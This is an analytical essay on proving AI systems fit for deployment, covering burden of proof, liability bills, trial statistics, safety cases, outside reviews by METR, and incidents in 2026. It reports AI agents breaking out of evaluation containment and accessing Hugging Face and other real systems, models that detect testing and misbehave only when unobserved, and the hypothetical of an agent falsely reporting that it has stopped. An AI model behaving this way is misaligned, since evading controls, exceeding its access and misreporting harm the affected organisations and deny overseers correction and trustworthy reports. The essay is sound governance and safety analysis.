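Advocates of affirmative safety want the developer to prove its case at that stage too. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, consider voluntary promises from AI companies inadequate against a risk of human extinction. The White House Accord is a promise of this kind. They propose an international body to oversee advanced AI, a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model, and a rule that developers must show the risks are acceptably low before carrying out critical experiments.

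Wasil and colleagues set out the evidence a developer might use to support its case to a regulator. It covers the model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings and how the company trained it, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

The main argument for this approach is that gaps in the evidence count against the developer, as they would against Birch. When an evaluation finds no danger, the regulator can ask how likely the evaluators were to find a problem if one existed. Two weeks of testing with limited access would help the developer very little.

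### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

Opponents reply that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, so a duty to do so would in effect ban AI development. Some people who accept the principle prefer to call it a burden of evidence. Under their version, a developer might report how much effort it put into red-teaming (having people attack the model to find its faults) and what they found. The regulator would weigh that evidence instead of demanding proof.

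The rent agents show how much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Alder's agent was initially 70 per cent likely to be fit. Suppose red-teamers test it with a method that exposes half of all unfit agents and never flags a fit one, and they find nothing. The agent is now about 82 per cent likely to be fit, which exceeds the 75 per cent threshold derived from the example's losses. Alder has met its burden, though it has not proved its agent fit in the everyday sense. The same result would raise Birch's agent only from 20 to 33 per cent, so it would remain excluded. At the criminal standard of 95 per cent, Alder's agent would also fail unless the method could expose at least about 88 per cent of unfit agents.

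So a duty on the developer is not a ban if the standard suits the possible losses. The objection that it amounts to a ban is much stronger when the possible loss is a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new model would cause one, and a search that would expose 99 of every 100 such models finds nothing. The risk is still about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, for a major biological threat. No present search is likely to be that good. For the most dangerous abilities, then, affirmative safety may well amount to a ban for now. Its supporters should admit this, though they can still argue that a model nobody can show to be safe enough should wait.

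A second worry is that strict rules would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones get ahead. This is a reason to apply the rules to every developer, which is partly why Miotti and Wasil want an international body. The worry is a serious objection to one country acting alone, especially if its own companies are the careful ones.

Others fear that regulators would rely on the wrong evidence. It may be easier to train a model not to deceive than to catch a deceptive one in a test, because a capable model could deceive the tester too. If the law defined "safe" as passing behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to improve training. A regulator can reduce this risk by accepting evidence about training, as Wasil and colleagues propose, but it then has to judge evidence that few people outside the companies understand.

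### Liability instead of a licence

Some opponents of licensing would rather let people sue. They argue that with a new technology, a regulator doesn't yet know what to ask for and may write rules that are out of date within a year. Courts can deal with actual injuries one at a time. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it does has reason to take care, and useful systems reach people without delay.

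The economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 when liability works better than regulation and when it works worse. Liability does better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it costs less to run because nobody goes to court unless there is harm. Regulation does better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Both sets of conditions apply to AI developers. They know their models far better than officials do, but a company worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it. Injured people might also never discover which model harmed them, or be able to prove that its developer was careless.

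The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, has drafted a bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, causing $3 billion of damage, the electricity company would have to prove that the model caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent or the model defective. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. If it had published the model for anyone to download, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

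Under the bill, the victim must still prove causation, which could be hard because an attacker might have used several companies' models, and the companies would hold the logs. The bill also does little about companies that cannot pay. The Future of Life Institute itself warns of harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and a developer might not be able to absorb it either. A model still goes into use if nobody proves anything about it, though the bill gives its developer more reason to check it first.

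It would apply only to catastrophes that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify. A wider European law on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by an AI system will have to prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A court can presume the defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also do so if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

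That law covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A tenant whom Birch's agent wrongly refused would normally have lost only money, so she could not use the law. She and the other 7,999 would each have to appeal against the refusal of their own claim.

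## What tests, safety cases and operating records can prove

Whoever has to prove an AI system fit to act can use test results, a safety case and the system's operating record. A developer that can run enough tests can already prove competence at a narrow, stable task almost to the criminal standard. Oversight-readiness is much harder to prove. In October 2026, outside reviewers of one leading developer offered only a best guess that the risk from its models was low.

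### How many trials a developer needs

Suppose a competence standard requires fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions, and an agent makes none in the developer's trials. This could still be luck. An agent with a serious error rate of exactly one in 10,000 narrowly fails the standard, but it has a 0.9999 chance of getting any single decision right. If the trials are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another, its chance of getting n decisions right in a row is 0.9999ⁿ.

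The developer needs enough trials to make such luck improbable. For 95 per cent confidence, the chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9999, which is about 30,000. The same calculation works for other levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Chance that a just-unfit agent passes | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | About 6,900 |
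| 95% | 5% | About 30,000 |
| 99% | 1% | About 46,000 |

An agent can get through 30,000 cases quickly, but somebody has to check its answers. One person checking ten a day, or 2,200 a year, would need nearly 14 years. Paying for that work would be a heavy expense for a small company, but it is reasonable if the agent will decide 200,000 benefit claims a year.

A fit agent can also fail a test that allows no errors. An agent that makes one error in 20,000 decisions errs half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some errors. About 47,400 trials with one error give the same confidence as 30,000 with none.

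But the developer must choose the plan in advance. If it runs 30,000 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 47,400, an agent that is only just unfit has nearly an 8 per cent chance of passing at one stage or the other.

### Why confidence is not the probability of fitness

"95 per cent confidence" means that an agent that falls just short of fitness would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being fit. To work out that chance, the certifier also needs to know what proportion of the agents taking the test are fit, and how often fit agents pass.

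Suppose fit agents err once in 100,000 decisions and unfit ones once in 10,000. In a test of 30,000 decisions with no errors allowed, 74 per cent of the fit agents and 5 per cent of the unfit ones would pass.

| Fit agents in every 100 tested | Fit agents that pass | Unfit agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passes is fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 50 | 37.0 | 2.5 | 94% |
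| 90 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 99% |

The same test result could therefore meet only the balance of probabilities, or something like the criminal standard, depending on what the certifier knew beforehand. The example is unfavourable to the test because it assumes that every unfit agent is only just unfit. An agent that erred once in 1,000 decisions would almost never pass. But a developer that adjusts its agents only until they pass will produce agents close to the limit.

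### One failure in 1,000 trials

Now suppose a smaller test of 1,000 trials, in which the agent makes one serious error. That is ten times the permitted rate, so an objector will call the agent unfit. But an agent exactly at the limit would make at least one error in 1,000 trials 9.5 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

This figure is above 5 per cent, so the objector cannot use the test to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the agent is unfit. The developer cannot use it to show that the agent is fit either, because an agent at the limit would make one error or none in 99.5 per cent of such tests.

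Whoever bears the burden of proof therefore loses. The certifier approves the agent if the objector must prove unfitness at 95 per cent confidence, and refuses it if the developer must prove fitness.

A certifier who works with probabilities can reach a result that is just as close. At the error rates in the last table, an unfit agent is about nine times as likely as a fit one to make exactly one error in 1,000 trials. After seeing that one error, a certifier who began 90 per cent sure that the agent was fit would be about 50 per cent sure, which is the evenly balanced case that worried the judges in *DiGilio*. One who began undecided would be about 90 per cent sure that the agent was unfit.

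A second error would have proved unfitness at 95 per cent confidence, because an agent at the limit makes two or more errors in only 0.5 per cent of such tests. So a larger test would often settle the question, and the developer is best placed to run one.

### Why real use is harder to predict

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the agent will meet the same kinds of case in use, and behave the same way, as in the trials. Any of these assumptions can be false.

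Suppose the developer makes its 30,000 test claims by inventing 300 tenants and writing 100 slightly different claims for each. If the agent treats all of a tenant's claims alike, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, and a clean result gives 3 per cent confidence instead of 95. Errors in use can also come in groups. An agent that misreads one landlord's standard tenancy agreement will make the same error for all of that landlord's tenants.

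Conditions also change after a test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this distribution shift. In one of its examples, evaluators fail to get round a model's safeguards, but the public later succeeds by putting in more combined effort. A new rent law could make half of the benefit agent's test cases out of date.

Clymer and colleagues also warn of "black swans", rare inputs that cause a catastrophic mistake. For example, one type of claim might occur once in 200,000 claims and make the agent send the whole day's payments to one account. A test of 30,000 ordinary claims would have a 14 per cent chance of including such a case, but a year of 200,000 claims would have a 63 per cent chance. The agent's error rate would still be well inside the limit of one in 10,000, because every serious error counts the same towards the limit, however bad it is.

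The worst problem for a test of oversight-readiness is a model that can tell when it is being tested. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment might have been weakened because the model knew it was being tested, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

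More trials do not expose agents that misbehave only when they detect no test. Suppose that of every 100 agents, 50 are fit, 40 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when they detect no test. A long test might remove all 40 that misbehave openly and pass the other 60. The 10 would then make up about 17 per cent of the remaining agents, up from 10 per cent of the original group. The certifier is right to prefer the agents that passed, but cannot use the test to identify those 10.

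### What a safety case adds

A developer can use a safety case to argue that its tests are relevant despite these problems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. Anyone who requires a safety case therefore puts the legal burden on the developer.

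A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons an argument might fail even though its evidence is true. Here is a very short safety case for stopping the agent that pays a company's bills.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Once a manager orders a stop, no payment leaves after ten seconds |
| Argument | The agent obeys the order, and if it doesn't, a separate switch cuts off its access to the bank |
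| Evidence | The agent obeyed in 2,000 drills, and the switch worked in another 2,000 |
| Defeater | The order and the switch use the same network, so one fault could disable both |

Two thousand drills without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670. If the agent and the switch each failed once in 670 attempts, independently of each other, both would fail together about once in 450,000. But if network faults cause most failures of both, they will usually fail together, and the second safeguard will add very little. In that case, the developer could move the switch to another network and repeat the drills, or make a more modest claim.

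Raising a defeater resembles discharging an evidential burden, because a critic needs only a specific and plausible doubt, which the developer must then answer. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that a reviewer consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that the developer, who often has no opponent, would face one as in a trial.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

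- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system could not cause one because of the restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. An inability argument therefore works only until a developer's models are capable enough to do serious harm. The developer must then make a new case, and may need to prove something about the models' disposition. None of the 16 examples they examine gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

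For the rarest and worst outcomes, a developer has to rely mainly on argument, as a nuclear reactor operator does. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in ten million on the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets this limit, a developer would have to operate it for about 30 million years without such an event.

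### Criticism of safety cases

Safety cases have had critics in other industries for years. Buhl and colleagues report the complaint that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that the science does not yet allow outsiders to "verify" AI safety cases, as some people want. She says companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to beat the benchmark.

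Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then form their own view without trusting the investigators' judgement. They could also tell good evaluators from those who are just friendly to the companies.

A safety case can cure vagueness, because the developer has to write down exactly what it claims. This works for the bill-paying agent, since anyone can time ten seconds. It helps less with a claim such as "this model will not resist human control", because the developer can divide it into 20 smaller claims and still have no reliable way to test the important ones. If Cotra is right about the state of measurement, a developer that had to prove such a claim beyond reasonable doubt would fail today, whatever the format of its argument.

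### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied its systemic risk assessments to models that people outside the company could use, and only in some cases to models used inside it. In August, however, OpenAI had to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

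OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September and said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

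OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI says it has adopted safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It says it trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. According to the company, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

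Most of the measures for the research stage support a control argument, so OpenAI does not first have to prove that a model is well disposed. An outsider could test the 35-second limit by ordering halts at random and timing them. (An agent that sent two payments a second could still send 70 before it stopped, which is one reason for keeping such a model away from anything valuable.)

The reviews at each stage are harder to assess. OpenAI decides whether its own safety case is good enough, so it both bears the burden of proof and acts as the certifier. The White House Accord's auditors would check only the company's controls.

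OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November measures, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules that cover matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

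### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most useful example of outside review so far concerns Anthropic. In August 2026 the company published an assessment of the risks from the models it had by mid-July. One section concludes that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend and does not want.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds that conclusion from eight main claims, much as a safety case would. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The third is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is still unknown to Anthropic. The sixth is that if such misalignment existed, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first and third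 claims. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, an early and modest form of the deference argument.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In safety-case terms, they accepted an inability argument and were much less impressed by the arguments from control and trustworthiness.

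They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusion during the company's checks. The criticisms are more credible because a company that wanted only praise would hardly have let them appear. Their publication does not show that the favourable part of the review is right, since METR had not investigated the models themselves for the review.

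METR had much more access in its later work on a different danger, AI that speeds up AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

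More access did not let the public check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other AI developers information that could speed up their work. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic itself decided whether it was good enough. An English prosecutor who wants to withhold material in the public interest has to ask a court.

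### How the same evidence can pass and fail

METR's October review supports Anthropic on the balance of probabilities. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, which means it thought a low risk more likely than not. The same review counts against the company under the criminal standard, because nobody can be sure of a conclusion if the methods behind it might have missed the danger.

Invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a company's methods classify a low risk as low 95 per cent of the time, but classify a high risk as low 60 per cent of the time. After a favourable result, a certifier who had thought low and high risk equally likely would be only 61 per cent sure that the risk was low. That meets the balance of probabilities but not the 75 per cent threshold from the benefit-claims example or the 95 per cent that stands in for "sure". If the methods classified only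 5 per cent of high risks as low, the certifier would be 95 per cent sure.

When a catastrophe is possible, a favourable best guess may be a poor reason for approval. Imagine a reviewer who is 80 per cent sure that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but thinks that otherwise it is 1 in 20. The overall chance is

(0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.0108,

or slightly more than 1 in 100. The reviewer can truthfully report that the risk is probably low, yet the average risk is more than ten times the low figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reviewer is wrong.

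If limited ability is the main reason to think the July models safe, METR's conclusion does not carry over to more capable models, even if Anthropic trains and monitors them in the same way.

### What the incidents of 2026 prove

Records of real use or of accidents during development can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

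OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

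The companies' critics and defenders disagree about how much this proves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic. The list includes a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to a security failure and also to two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

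The second explanation is more convincing. A configuration error explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it carried on there. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where it had deliberately been given access, so misconfiguration was not the cause. Still, attacking what appears to be a simulation is weaker evidence of a bad disposition than attacking a system known to be real.

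All these models were running without some of their usual safeguards, so the incidents do not prove that the released versions are unfit. But they count against a trustworthiness argument, because a trustworthy model should stay within its limits even without safeguards. A control argument for the released versions could still hold if the missing safeguards would have prevented the attacks.

It is hard to turn these incidents into an error rate. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), or one incident in every 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts, which makes the rate one in 120 million. A certifier needs to know how often the model misused a chance to reach a real system, and in most of the 481 million transcripts it probably had no such chance. If it had only 400 chances, it would have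 misused one in every 100.

The first scan missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was found only in August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR. So a developer that reports no incidents must also show that it would have found any that occurred. If its monitoring catches only half of all serious errors, 30,000 decisions with no recorded errors provide about as much evidence as 15,000 fully checked ones, and confidence that the agent meets the one-in-10,000 standard falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

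A period without incidents is better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. In its March review, METR wrote that it was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That reasoning works for problems that would show up every day, but an accident that happens once a year on average has an 89 per cent chance of not happening in any given six weeks.

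### When to reopen a certificate

English judges must keep a defendant's fitness under review throughout the trial. A certifier has at least as much reason to keep an AI system under review, because the developer may update it, give it new tools or move it to another task. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds, and revoke the certificate if new evidence invalidates the case.

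For competence, the certifier can set the trigger in advance. An agent that makes one serious error per 10,000 decisions will average 20 in a year of 200,000 claims. If staff find every error and the errors are independent, the certifier can interpret the year's total as follows, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Serious errors in the year | What the record proves | If the developer must prove fitness | If the objector must prove unfitness |
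|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | The agent is fit | The agent stays in use | The agent stays in use |
| 13 to 28 | Neither fitness nor unfitness | The certificate ends | The agent stays in use |
| 29 or more | The agent is unfit | The certificate ends | The certificate ends |

The middle band is wide, even after 200,000 real decisions. Ending a certificate automatically for 13 errors would be harsh, because an agent well within the standard, averaging 14 errors a year, would lose its certificate more often than not. It would be better to treat a total in that band as a reason to reopen the question and look at the errors.

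For oversight-readiness, one failure should be enough to reopen the certificate. If the bill-paying agent ignores a genuine order to stop, or falsely reports that it has stopped, the certifier should not wait for a statistically convincing number of repeats. The failure contradicts a specific claim in the safety case, and the next order to stop may matter more.

Under Judge Weeramantry's two-stage rule, whoever asks for the review would only have to produce evidence of the incident. The developer should then have to prove what caused the failure, that the repair works, and that its earlier tests still apply to the repaired system. Showing that it had fixed the configuration would not be enough if the model had also ignored its limits. If the repair changed the model, the developer could reuse old results only for behaviour it can show is unchanged, and might have to rerun many of its 30,000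 trials.

Such a rule could discourage developers from looking for incidents. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more to report than one that searches none, and would look worse if the certifier only counted reports. So the certifier should set a minimum amount of searching, and also treat a failure to search as a ground for reopening the certificate.
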